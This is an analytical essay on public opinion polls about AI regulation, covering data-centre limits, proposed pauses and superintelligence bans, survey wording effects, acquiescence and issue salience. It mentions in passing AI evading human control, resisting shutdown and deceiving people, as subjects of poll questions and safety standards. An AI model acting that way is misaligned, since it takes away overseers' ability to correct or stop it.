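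One likely reason is that the guardrails covered the AI's behaviour and the fate of workers, but not data centres' effects on electricity bills, water or noise. A rule against AI-designed bioweapons does not address an objection to a data centre's power consumption. An option that protected households from higher electricity bills might have reduced the 38% further.

The nine-point lead for regulated data centres is the least secure of the six results. The margin of error on that lead, allowing for the weighting, is just under eight points. The lead comes almost entirely from Republicans, while Democrats split evenly. The toplines list the winning option second in all six contests. If respondents saw the options in that order, a slight tendency to choose the lower answer could explain part of the lead. The institute says it used neutral ordering but doesn't explain what that involved. Order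 could hardly explain the much larger gap between standards and a ban.

Even the institute's report mistakenly treats a choice between two options as a general preference. It says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures come from a question where the only other option was an unregulated data centre. When respondents could refuse a data centre altogether, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the one with guardrails.

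Real votes can have the same limitation, because a ballot measure usually lets people only accept or reject one proposal. The local limits that passed in November 2026 therefore do not show how many of their supporters would have settled for a regulated data centre.

### Slowing down without stopping

The institute's survey predates the September 2026 resignations, warnings and calls for a slowdown, which might have made a halt more attractive. The CBS News poll, published on 18 September, suggests that there was still no majority for one. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and pessimism about AI outweighed optimism, but the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it. This may be partly because respondents were hopeful about scientific advances from AI, which a halt would put at risk. Quinnipiac's September poll also found widespread fear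 and limited support for a halt.

The CBS result supports the institute's view that voters don't want to halt AI development, but not its view that they want safety standards. Wanting slower development is different from wanting standards, because a company could meet every standard and still release a more powerful model each month. If voters care about the pace itself, they may want something stricter than the standards in the institute's survey, such as a limit on how quickly companies can train larger models. The survey offered no such option between standards and a ban.

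### The case for a ban despite these results

Sanders and Casar can answer that their bill doesn't make voters choose between safety rules and a ban. It combines a pause on advanced AI with the safety rules that would end the pause, including a requirement to submit plans before development. The ban covers only superintelligence and systems showing certain warning signs of it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. A voter who picked standards over a ban in June could support most of the bill. The survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned also supports this answer, since many respondents favored both heavily regulated development and an immediate pause.

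Voters' second choices also matter, because the option they like most may not reach the floor of Congress. No federal standards for frontier AI have become law yet. If a ban came up for a vote and the realistic alternative was to do nothing, the relevant comparison would be the one the ban won by 63% to 17%. The institute calls that result "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This is a reasonable account of people's motives, but it doesn't mean they would object if the ban passed.

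People disagree more fundamentally about whether standards can do what the survey option promised. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The institute's standards would require guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, but the institute notes in its own report that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. If no company could meet the requirement, enforcing it strictly would amount to banning the models concerned, while accepting something less would deny voters the protection they chose. Supporters of standards can reply that a legal duty gives companies a reason to solve the problem, and that some dangers, such as help with bioweapons, may be easier to prevent than others.

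Ban supporters could use one result from the June survey itself. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they show they can control it. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this and chosen standards over the ban, even though the statement and the ban would each hold back some AI until someone had shown it to be safe.

Acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with statements they are shown, probably explains part of the contradiction, because the statement came with no alternative. It is also easier to agree that companies should not do something than to support making it illegal. The two proposals also differ in coverage. The ban applied to every system more powerful than those of June 2026, which, read literally, includes a slightly better version of the chatbot a respondent already used. The statement applied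 only to AI smarter than humans. But the ban was temporary, which probably made it easier to accept than a permanent one. The institute did not test standards against the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, which is permanent and narrower than the ban in the survey.

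## The view that the majorities are too soft to count as a mandate

Many voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted companies to hold off building AI smarter than humans, yet preferred safety standards to a ban. A careful voter could defend both answers, but a sceptic would suspect that many of these people had never thought about either question and answered each on the spot.

Some researchers who ran early polls on AI had this worry about their own results. Opponents of regulation worry instead that it would weaken the United States' competitive position. In its AI Action Plan, the White House opposed regulating AI on the grounds that it would impede American dominance, according to *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. TIME reported in 2024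 that technology executives and lobbyists had repeatedly warned that heavy rules would hand the advantage to China. If they are right, a poll that doesn't mention this tradeoff measures support for regulation without it, which no government can offer.

### Opinions made up on the spot

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who had no opinion until the interviewer asked. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them switched sides on policy questions from one interview to the next.

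In Converse's model of the switching, some people hold a fixed view and repeat it every time, while everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. Half of the second group will give the same answer twice by chance, so if 40% of a sample switches sides between two interviews, about 80% must be answering at random and only 20% have a real view. The third interview makes it possible to test the model. If it is right, anyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. On a question about electric power and housing, the answers fitted this prediction almost perfectly. On other questions the fit was close, with signs that a few people had really changed their minds.

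In a more famous demonstration, George Bishop's team at the University of Cincinnati asked people around 1980 whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion anyway, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), and Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". Other researchers got similar results with real laws that hardly anyone had heard of. In both sets of experiments, the share with an opinion fell to about one in ten when interviewers first gave people the option of saying they had none.

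These findings are less damning than they sound. Two-thirds of Bishop's respondents declined to judge a law that didn't exist, even though the question didn't offer that option. Pierce and Rose (1974) re-examined the interviews from 1956 to 1960 and rejected the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. They argued that answers can vary without being random. Someone mildly in favour of a policy might agree one year and hesitate the next. Later researchers developed the related idea that most people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever is on their mind at the time.

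Attitudes to AI often seem ambivalent. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About 70% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. Asked whether creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, 27% agreed, 50% disagreed and 24% chose the midpoint. Opinion split almost evenly on the opposing statement, that the benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, and 31% chose the midpoint. People can choose the midpoint because they have no opinion or because they are torn, and the difference matters when judging whether there is a mandate.

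Voters are also less sure about AI policy than about priorities. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 76% put safety ahead of innovation in AI, 12% put innovation first and 11% weren't sure. But 29% had no view on how Trump was handling AI policy, compared with 2% who had no view of his performance as president. Among Republicans, 42% had no view on his handling of AI policy. Many voters seem to lean one way on AI without having followed what the government is doing about it.

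Still, people without real views can't produce a large majority just by answering at random. Suppose a two-way question comes out 65% to 35%, and 30% of respondents answered at random. They would have added about 15 points to each side, so the people with real views split 50 to 20, a larger majority than the published one. If 70% had answered at random, everyone with a real view would have to be in favour to produce the same result. For the sceptics' argument to work, something must push uncertain people in one direction, such as leading wording or a habit of agreeing.

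### The 2023 pause polls

Early in 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans about such a pause in three slightly different ways, and between 58% and 61% supported it. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have suggested to respondents that supporting the pause was the sensible answer.

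Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to remove the hint in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults, which they reported on the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents read that "some" technology leaders had signed, followed by a short account of why "other technology leaders" disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

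The seven- to ten-point drop looks like an effect of leading wording, but part of it may have come from people moving into the neutral group. Among those who took a side, 67% supported the pause in the reworded poll, compared with roughly three-quarters in YouGov's. One of YouGov's versions also included an opposing argument, and 60% were still in favour, with 21% against.

Another survey from that year makes the effect of wording even harder to isolate. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, put YouGov's pause questions to 1,099 adults from online panels between May and July. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a later summary, reports 69% support. So asking different people the same question a few weeks later raised support by about as much as rewording the question had lowered it. By then the news had changed, and the respondents were partway through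 a long questionnaire about AI, much of it about risk.

Other comparisons from 2023 support the sceptics more strongly. In January, Monmouth University found 55% in favour and 41% opposed when it asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The results differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 9% of Monmouth's sample saying it would, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities'. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer possible answers. Opinions that differ this much between polls three months apart aren't very firm, and Elsey and Moss warned that their own questions might be collecting pseudo-opinions.

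These polls were taken within months of ChatGPT's release, when most people had little experience with the technology. The size of the majority was soft, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every version of the pause question and both versions of the agency question.

### People who agreed with both sides

The survey by Pauketat and colleagues is part of a series from the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to animals and digital minds. The survey can also be used to estimate acquiescence, or habitual agreement, because respondents rated the sentence "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and, separately, the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support".

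Of those who gave an opinion, 71% agreed with the first sentence and 37% with the second. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have agreed with both. If everyone had taken a side and a tendency to agree with any statement had inflated both figures equally, subtracting four points from each would correct for it, leaving 67% for slowing AI and 33% against. The correction would be larger if some people were really neutral. If a fifth of the sample were, the corrected figures would be 57% and 23%.

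Average scores give a cleaner estimate, because they count neutral answers too. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report averages of 4.90 for the supporting sentence and 3.40 for the opposing one, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A perfectly consistent person who scored 6 on one would score 2 on the other, so the two averages should add up to 8. They add up to 8.30. Splitting the excess evenly gives

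4.90 − 0.15 = 4.75,

which is still well above the midpoint of 4. Acquiescence would then account for about a sixth of the apparent lean towards slowing AI.

The same calculation works on two statements in the survey by Eom and colleagues, that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person and that it will make life worse. Their average scores were 4.22 and 4.01, which implies that each is inflated by 0.11 points.

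Acquiescence may not explain all of this excess. Some people may have skimmed the second sentence and missed the word "oppose", in which case the 37% is too high and the 71% is about right. Others may favour some laws that slow AI and oppose others. Bullock and colleagues used several separate statements, instead of making people choose one position, to capture such mixed preferences.

More seriously, agreement barely changed with the severity of the proposal. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 71% support for public campaigns to slow AI and 64%, only seven points less, for a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. In the same survey, 71% agreed with regulation to slow AI development, but only 49% said development was too fast, or about 60% excluding those who were unsure. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wariness of AI rather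 than weighing each policy.

### The comparison with factory farming

Sceptics of the early pause polls pointed out that almost half of American adults say they support a ban on factory farming. Few people expect Congress to pass one soon, and most of those who say they support it still buy factory-farmed meat. On this view, agreeing with an idea in a survey is weak evidence that someone would back a specific law, let alone campaign for it.

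The usual reply is that people would give up less under a pause on AI. A farming ban would take away cheap meat, eggs and milk that they buy every week, while a pause on training new models would leave existing chatbots running. People may also exaggerate their opposition to factory farming because they think it is the respectable answer. Elsey and Moss looked for similar misreporting on AI by asking people what share of the population thought AI was likely to cause extinction, on the theory that people attribute to others beliefs they are embarrassed to admit. The respondents' estimates gave no clear sign that they were hiding or exaggerating their own views.

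When researchers repeated the Sentience Institute's farming survey, they found support closer to 15%. No result in the AI polls has fallen that far. Rewording the question lowered support for the 2023 pause from about 60% to 51%, and support for federal oversight in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey never fell below 59% on any of its eight questions.

### What people would give up

Whether an AI restriction requires less sacrifice depends on what people expect to lose from it. Pollsters have mostly mentioned one possible loss, America's lead over China.

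In October 2026, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that 67% in both states wanted reasonable safety rules for AI even if that sometimes meant losing the country's lead over other nations. About a quarter preferred to put innovation first with fewer rules. Republicans chose safety measures by 56% to 38% in Ohio and by 50% to 39% in Iowa. If about 200 of the Iowans were Republicans, that 11-point lead could be due to chance.

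The question included only a small drawback to restriction. Hardly anyone opposes "reasonable" measures, and a country that isn't always first may still be first most of the time. Other polls have included smaller and larger drawbacks, and support for restriction falls as the drawbacks grow.

| Poll | Possible cost of restriction | For restriction | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | AI develops more slowly | 86% | 9% |
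| Schmidt's firm, Iowa, October 2026 (Stanciuc) | The US is not always first | 67% | 24% |
| Schmidt's firm, Ohio, October 2026 (Stanciuc) | The US is not always first | 67% | 26% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China takes the lead | 43% | 33% |

The pollsters asked different groups of voters about different rules, so the trade-off can't explain all of the decline. But the last row is the best evidence for the opponents' argument, because it is the only one without a majority and has the most undecided voters. Even so, more voters supported restriction than opposed it when the question named China as the possible winner.

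Two questions in an older poll seem to contradict this, but neither asked people to accept falling behind. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, TIME reported. The careful option involved keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China had a reason to choose it. The other question was whether the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Half of voters said yes, while 23% wanted to build as fast as possible for a decisive advantage over China.

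None of the polls discussed so far included a question about whether people would accept a delayed cancer treatment or a lost job in exchange for a restriction. A question about jobs would be difficult to write, because many people expect AI to eliminate them. Most of the adults in the poll Labow reported who want the government to protect workers would probably see job losses as a reason for limits.

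General appeals to lost benefits have had little effect. One version of the 2023 pause question cited critics who said AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits", without naming any specific benefits. In CISSM's 2025 survey, majorities were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured all five proposals.

Describing a more specific benefit can shift opinion. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read a positive message about AI's effects on the environment. Those people became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. In a real campaign over an AI law, the industry could pay for many messages about medicine and growth, and no poll so far has exposed voters to anything comparable.

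### How much voters care

The sceptics' clearest result is on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with others. In the September 2026 poll that Gold reported, 1,502 registered voters said which issues they cared about, and AI came last of 13, even though that month's warnings had put its dangers in the news. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, had just launched the organisation that commissioned the poll, so its sponsor had no reason to play the issue down.

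Asking people directly whether AI frightens them can hide how low it ranks among their concerns. In Quinnipiac's poll that same month, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. Worry about AI may well have grown since then, though the September ranking suggests that AI is still seldom one of voters' main concerns.

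Politicians have an incentive to judge correctly which issues change how people vote. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates in August 2026 whether they backed Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, and about half didn't respond. Hardly anyone criticised it either. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to doing so when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

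Candidates in that year's midterms were much bolder about data centres. The Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan backed a one-year moratorium on new centres, and the Democrat running for governor of Ohio wanted a conditional moratorium. Data centres affect the voters who live near them, whereas the risks of superintelligence aren't specific to any district.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) argues that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If this is right, campaigners might not raise AI's salience by making it a fight between the parties, and agreement between the parties helps them partly because neither party has made the issue its own.

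### The midterms and the reply to the sceptics

The elections of November 2026 don't settle how much AI matters to voters. As Hashim and Smith judged, AI was rarely a main issue outside local contests. Before the vote, Schmidt's firm had found that more than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who favoured AI safety. Questions like that overstate an issue's influence because they leave out everything else that might decide the vote. Bores, probably the candidate most closely identified with AI safety, had already lost his bid for Congress, but a single race in New York has too many possible explanations to be strong evidence.

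The 30 or so local limits on data centres are firmer evidence, because people cast binding votes on them. They show that opposition to AI's physical infrastructure can survive a campaign, but not that support for a pause on frontier AI can, since nobody voted on a pause.

Supporters of restriction can reply that an opinion doesn't have to decide someone's vote to be real. Most voters have never chosen a candidate because of the rules for testing medicines, but it would be odd to conclude that they don't want medicines tested. A ranking of 13 issues with AI at the bottom compares its importance with that of things like the cost of living. It doesn't measure how firmly people hold their views on AI. Because few people vote on the issue, a lawmaker can probably ignore those views without being punished at the polls, but also has little to fear from voters for acting on them.

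This reply only works if the opinions are more than noise. Steady poll results from year to year are weak evidence of that, because random answers also average out to much the same total each time. The consistency of people's answers across related questions is stronger evidence. In the 2023 data, Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were considerably more likely to support both slowing it and banning its advanced forms, even after allowing for their demographics and their trust in government and industry. Habitual agreement could produce some of that pattern, but it would also make people who agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots" more likely to agree with slowing AI down. They tended to disagree instead, with a correlation of −0.46 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation).

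Salience can also change quickly. In late 2025, when Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centres, most Democrats whom reporters asked rejected the idea. By August 2026, Axios found, candidates from both parties were proposing pauses in their own states, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

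## What people understand by AI, superintelligence and a pause

People can hold firm opinions about restricting AI and still be wrong about what the restriction would do. A voter who fully understood a proposed pause would know what its terms refer to, what the law already requires and what the pause would change. Of these three, researchers have most often studied whether people understand the terms. They have mostly asked whether people have heard of any existing laws on AI, which tests awareness more than knowledge. No published survey appears to have tested whether people who support a pause or a ban can state what it would cover.

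### What comes to mind as "AI"

Two polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. When Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, they split 42% to 41%. In Pew's poll, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned.

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* traces the conflict to what respondents had in mind. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked a census-matched sample of 500 American adults the Ipsos question, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had pictured generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Others had pictured virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

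The bigger divide was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who considered any effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. In the first group, 62% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. In the second group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven's design can't establish its conclusion that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. People were interviewed after they answered, so someone who had just called AI harmful might have mentioned job losses to justify that answer. People who already distrust AI may also be more inclined to think about society. A better test would have told a random half of the sample to consider society before answering. The study also didn't fully explain the original conflict, because its overall result of 50% to 20% was far from Ipsos's near-tie and it didn't repeat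 Pew's question.

The Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues is better evidence for the same idea, because the same people rated AI's risks both to society and to themselves. About 49% put the risk to society in the top two of five categories, while 24% did so for the risk to themselves. The ratings for benefits were nearly equal, at 26% for society and 25% for themselves. People deciding whether the government should restrict AI are presumably thinking about society, so it makes sense that someone could use ChatGPT every day and still want limits on the industry.

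"AI" also covers a lot of software that a pause on frontier models wouldn't affect. Eom and colleagues gave respondents a definition whose examples included self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces, and apps that recommend music. When they asked separately about generative AI, a smaller share (40%) saw a high risk to society, though the published answer scales differ slightly. In everyday life people have no definition to refer to, and YouGov warns that many may not realise when they are using AI. Some of the majority who say AI is moving too fast may therefore be thinking of a recommendation feed or a customer-service line.

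### Superintelligence and a pause in poll questions

Nobody has everyday experience of superintelligence, so pollsters usually have to describe it, and their descriptions set very different standards. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports the oldest description in the table, from a 2018 survey that asked Americans when such a system would exist.

| Survey | Term | How well the AI must perform | At what |
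|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence | Better than the median person | Almost all economically relevant tasks |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Expert-level AI | As well as skilled experts | A wide range of tasks |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI | Far better than the best people | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Superintelligent AI | Outsmarts people | Almost every field |

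An AI could beat the median person at most paid work long before it could beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best general at strategy. In the 2025 survey, more respondents wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI than on expert-level AI, so they seem to notice such differences.

The 2025 description of superhuman AI also went beyond a definition. It listed abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war, and stated that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. This forecast may have made a halt seem more urgent. But the description also mentioned scientific discoveries beyond human reach, so not everything in it was a threat.

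Without a definition, people have to supply their own standard, and some think AI has already met it. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI with people at different kinds of thinking. On questions requiring complex reasoning, 33% said AI was better and 28% said it was worse. On factual questions, 44% said it was better and 18% said it was worse. Some people might therefore think the AI Policy Institute's statement that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" applies to the chatbots they already use.

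The word "pause" is similarly unclear about duration. The open letter behind the 2023 polls called for a pause of at least six months. The pause in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey would last until developers had proved advanced AI safe, which could take a year or never happen. Respondents can therefore support a pause while imagining anything from a short delay to an indefinite halt.

Testing whether supporters understand a proposal would be easy. An interviewer could ask people who had just backed a ban on superintelligence whether the ban would cover the chatbot they use now, next year's version, or a program that reads medical scans, and whether it would ever expire. The interviewer could then check their answers against the proposal's text. Until someone does this, we can't infer from the size of a majority for a pause how many of its members have the same pause in mind.

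### What people say in their own words

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults answer questions aloud into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted their answers.

The opening question asked participants how they felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) eroding the truth. Only a few people said that AI's builders don't seem to be in control of it. One 28-year-old Republican from New Jersey found AI helpful but added, "I don't know how much longer I will be able to support it."

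Some interviewees raised regulation without prompting, which is useful evidence for campaigners. But the fear of losing control of AI, which is the main reason for banning superintelligence, was much less common than worries about work and truth. The interviews took place months before the public warnings of September 2026, so this fear may have become more common since.

Most respondents also had little to say about particular AI companies, because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Slingshot had named six companies and given a well-known product for most of them. The six included Palantir, known mainly for data-analysis software, and makers of frontier models such as OpenAI and Google. A voter who can't tell these companies apart probably doesn't know which of them a pause on frontier AI would apply to.

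People's views on AI in war can depend heavily on the example they are given. When one question asked what people thought of AI being used in war, most answers leaned against it. Another question described how the American military said it had used AI to process data and identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first 24 hours. In response, more people expressed support than any other view. According to Slingshot Strategies, respondents distinguished between AI as a tool for analysis and AI as a decision-maker.

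The firm attributes the change to the move from an abstract question to a specific one, but the content of the examples could also explain it. The "abstract" question had a long introduction about how Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then blacklisted the company. The Iran question described a military success in the military's own terms, with a focus on speed. Under either explanation, opposition to "AI in war" wasn't opposition to every use of AI in war. Opposition to "superintelligence" might not hold either once someone describes a specific benefit, such as a cancer drug it might discover.

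Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, gave participants even more control by using Polis, software that lets people write short statements and vote on one another's. More than 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population on most characteristics, cast 87,317 votes. The organisers supplied about 150 statements to start, and participants wrote about 1,000 more.

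Participants treated privacy and surveillance as the most important topic, followed by regulation and accountability, deepfakes and misinformation, job losses, and education. The software also sorts people into groups that vote alike. The larger group, of 773 people, was keen on regulation of all kinds. The other 273 were more often Republican, more hopeful about AI and a bit more worried about government overreach. Both groups agreed that AI needs regulation to prevent misuse and protect privacy, and that social media companies should label posts made by AI.

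Most of these demands concern how people and companies use AI. Labelling fake videos, for example, would not slow the training of a frontier model. The organisers' starting statements may have steered the discussion, and conflict and existential risk did come up as a topic, though it was not among the top five. Still, together with the Slingshot interviews, the exercise suggests that when Americans come up with AI restrictions on their own, they think first of rules against familiar harms.

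### What people know about AI and existing law

Surveys that test knowledge of AI have mostly tested what it can do. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 quiz of 16 questions, only 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, while 61% got between 8 and 11 and 15% got fewer than 8. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate text. Just under half answered correctly on whether it can deceive people, and fewer on whether it can act to avoid being shut down.

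People know more about the mistakes AI makes. In the Wisconsin survey, 74% agreed that a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong, and 68% rejected the idea that an internet connection stops it from making things up. Only 40% said they knew what it means to say AI is "hallucinating", the industry's word for making things up, so familiarity with the vocabulary is a poor measure of people's understanding.

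Awareness of AI laws is much lower. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 83% of people across 47 countries knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Awareness was highest in China, at 49%, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, even though the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets stricter duties for riskier ones, was already in force there.

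In the same study, 70% said AI regulation was needed and 43% thought current safeguards were adequate. Only 17% knew of any AI law or policy, so at least a quarter of respondents thought the safeguards were adequate without knowing of any such law or policy. Some may have been thinking of general laws on fraud, privacy or discrimination, which often apply to AI.

A German poll found the same combination of strong views and little awareness. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* describes a Forsa survey of 1,001 people. Its sponsor, the TÜV Association, represents inspection and certification companies and wanted the law put into effect quickly. In the survey, 72% hadn't heard of the law and 68% had little or no confidence in government policy to control AI's risks, so at least 40% distrusted the policy without having heard of its central law. By contrast, CEDMO's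 *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe* reports that about 80% of people in nine European countries knew ChatGPT by the end of 2025.

Such figures are harder to interpret in the United States. No federal law restricts frontier AI, so Americans who say they know of one might be thinking of a state law, an executive order or something that doesn't exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 that 76% of adults had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, but this measures exposure to news about the technology rather than knowledge of the law. No quiz on American AI law seems to exist.

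It's not clear that knowing about the EU's AI law would change people's support for it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reanalysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the law was still a proposal. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which each answer depends directly on only a few others. Whether people had heard of the law depended mainly on their interest in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Support for legal requirements depended more on their political leanings and whether they considered current policy adequate. The model can't prove what causes what, because the researchers decided in advance that some factors, such as exposure to news, could influence opinions but not the reverse.

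People's views on particular uses of AI don't match the EU law very well. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026), 1,421 laypeople assessed 48 AI systems. On average, they saw moderate risk in all 48 and wanted them regulated but not prohibited. This is stricter than the law for harmless systems and milder for the worst. Their preference for regulation resembles that of American voters who chose safety standards over a ban.

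### Opinion after a briefing

If people know little about a proposal, a pollster can explain it before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does this in what it calls a policymaking simulation. Respondents read a briefing, rate how convincing they find arguments for and against a proposal, and then give their recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the strongest available. For the program's 2024 survey, the researchers also used a readability test to make sure someone with a high-school education could follow the text.

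The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire for a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The table shows support for the survey's five domestic proposals alongside the 2024 results that CISSM reports.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions about people before anyone uses it | 81% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
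| Audit such systems already in use | 77% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Make companies tell the government on request how they trained such systems | 72% | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| Label deepfakes shown to the public | 83% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign adverts | 84% | 80% | 83% | 78% |

Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each of the five arguments against testing AI before use convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for the arguments in favour. The counter-argument that most respondents found convincing was that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. For the argument that existing laws already deal with the problem, the figure was 62%. Since 79% supported testing, at least 41% must have wanted the new rule even though they found that argument convincing to some degree.

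Most respondents also considered testing more than tolerable. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated it above 5 and 15% rated it exactly 5.

These results address some of the doubts about non-attitudes, because respondents were briefed before they answered. The survey can't show how the briefing changed their answers, because it had no comparison group that answered without one. The briefing may also have raised support for the proposals, because it compared AI testing with the testing of new drugs, an analogy that one of the opposing arguments then had to counter.

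Even a careful briefing can describe something different from the bill. Under the proposal in the survey, an AI program that failed its tests couldn't go into general use. The questionnaire's notes trace this idea to the EU's AI Act and cite a "similar" bill by Senator Ron Wyden, which would require companies to assess their systems' impact and fix any problems. That is a weaker requirement than approval before release. The 79% therefore doesn't measure support for Wyden's bill as written, though people who favour the stricter rule might well accept the milder one.

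Pollsters can also write the description of a policy with someone who opposes it. The AI Policy Institute did this in September 2024 with an economist who opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024) reports the result from 1,018 likely voters in California. Agreeing on the wording with an opponent removes an obvious objection to a campaign group's poll, but few pollsters have done this when asking about pauses or bans.

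Deliberative polls go further than briefings by bringing people together to discuss an issue. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to consider the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which makes it possible to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of changes in the news. Participants discussed software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing, rather than generative AI.

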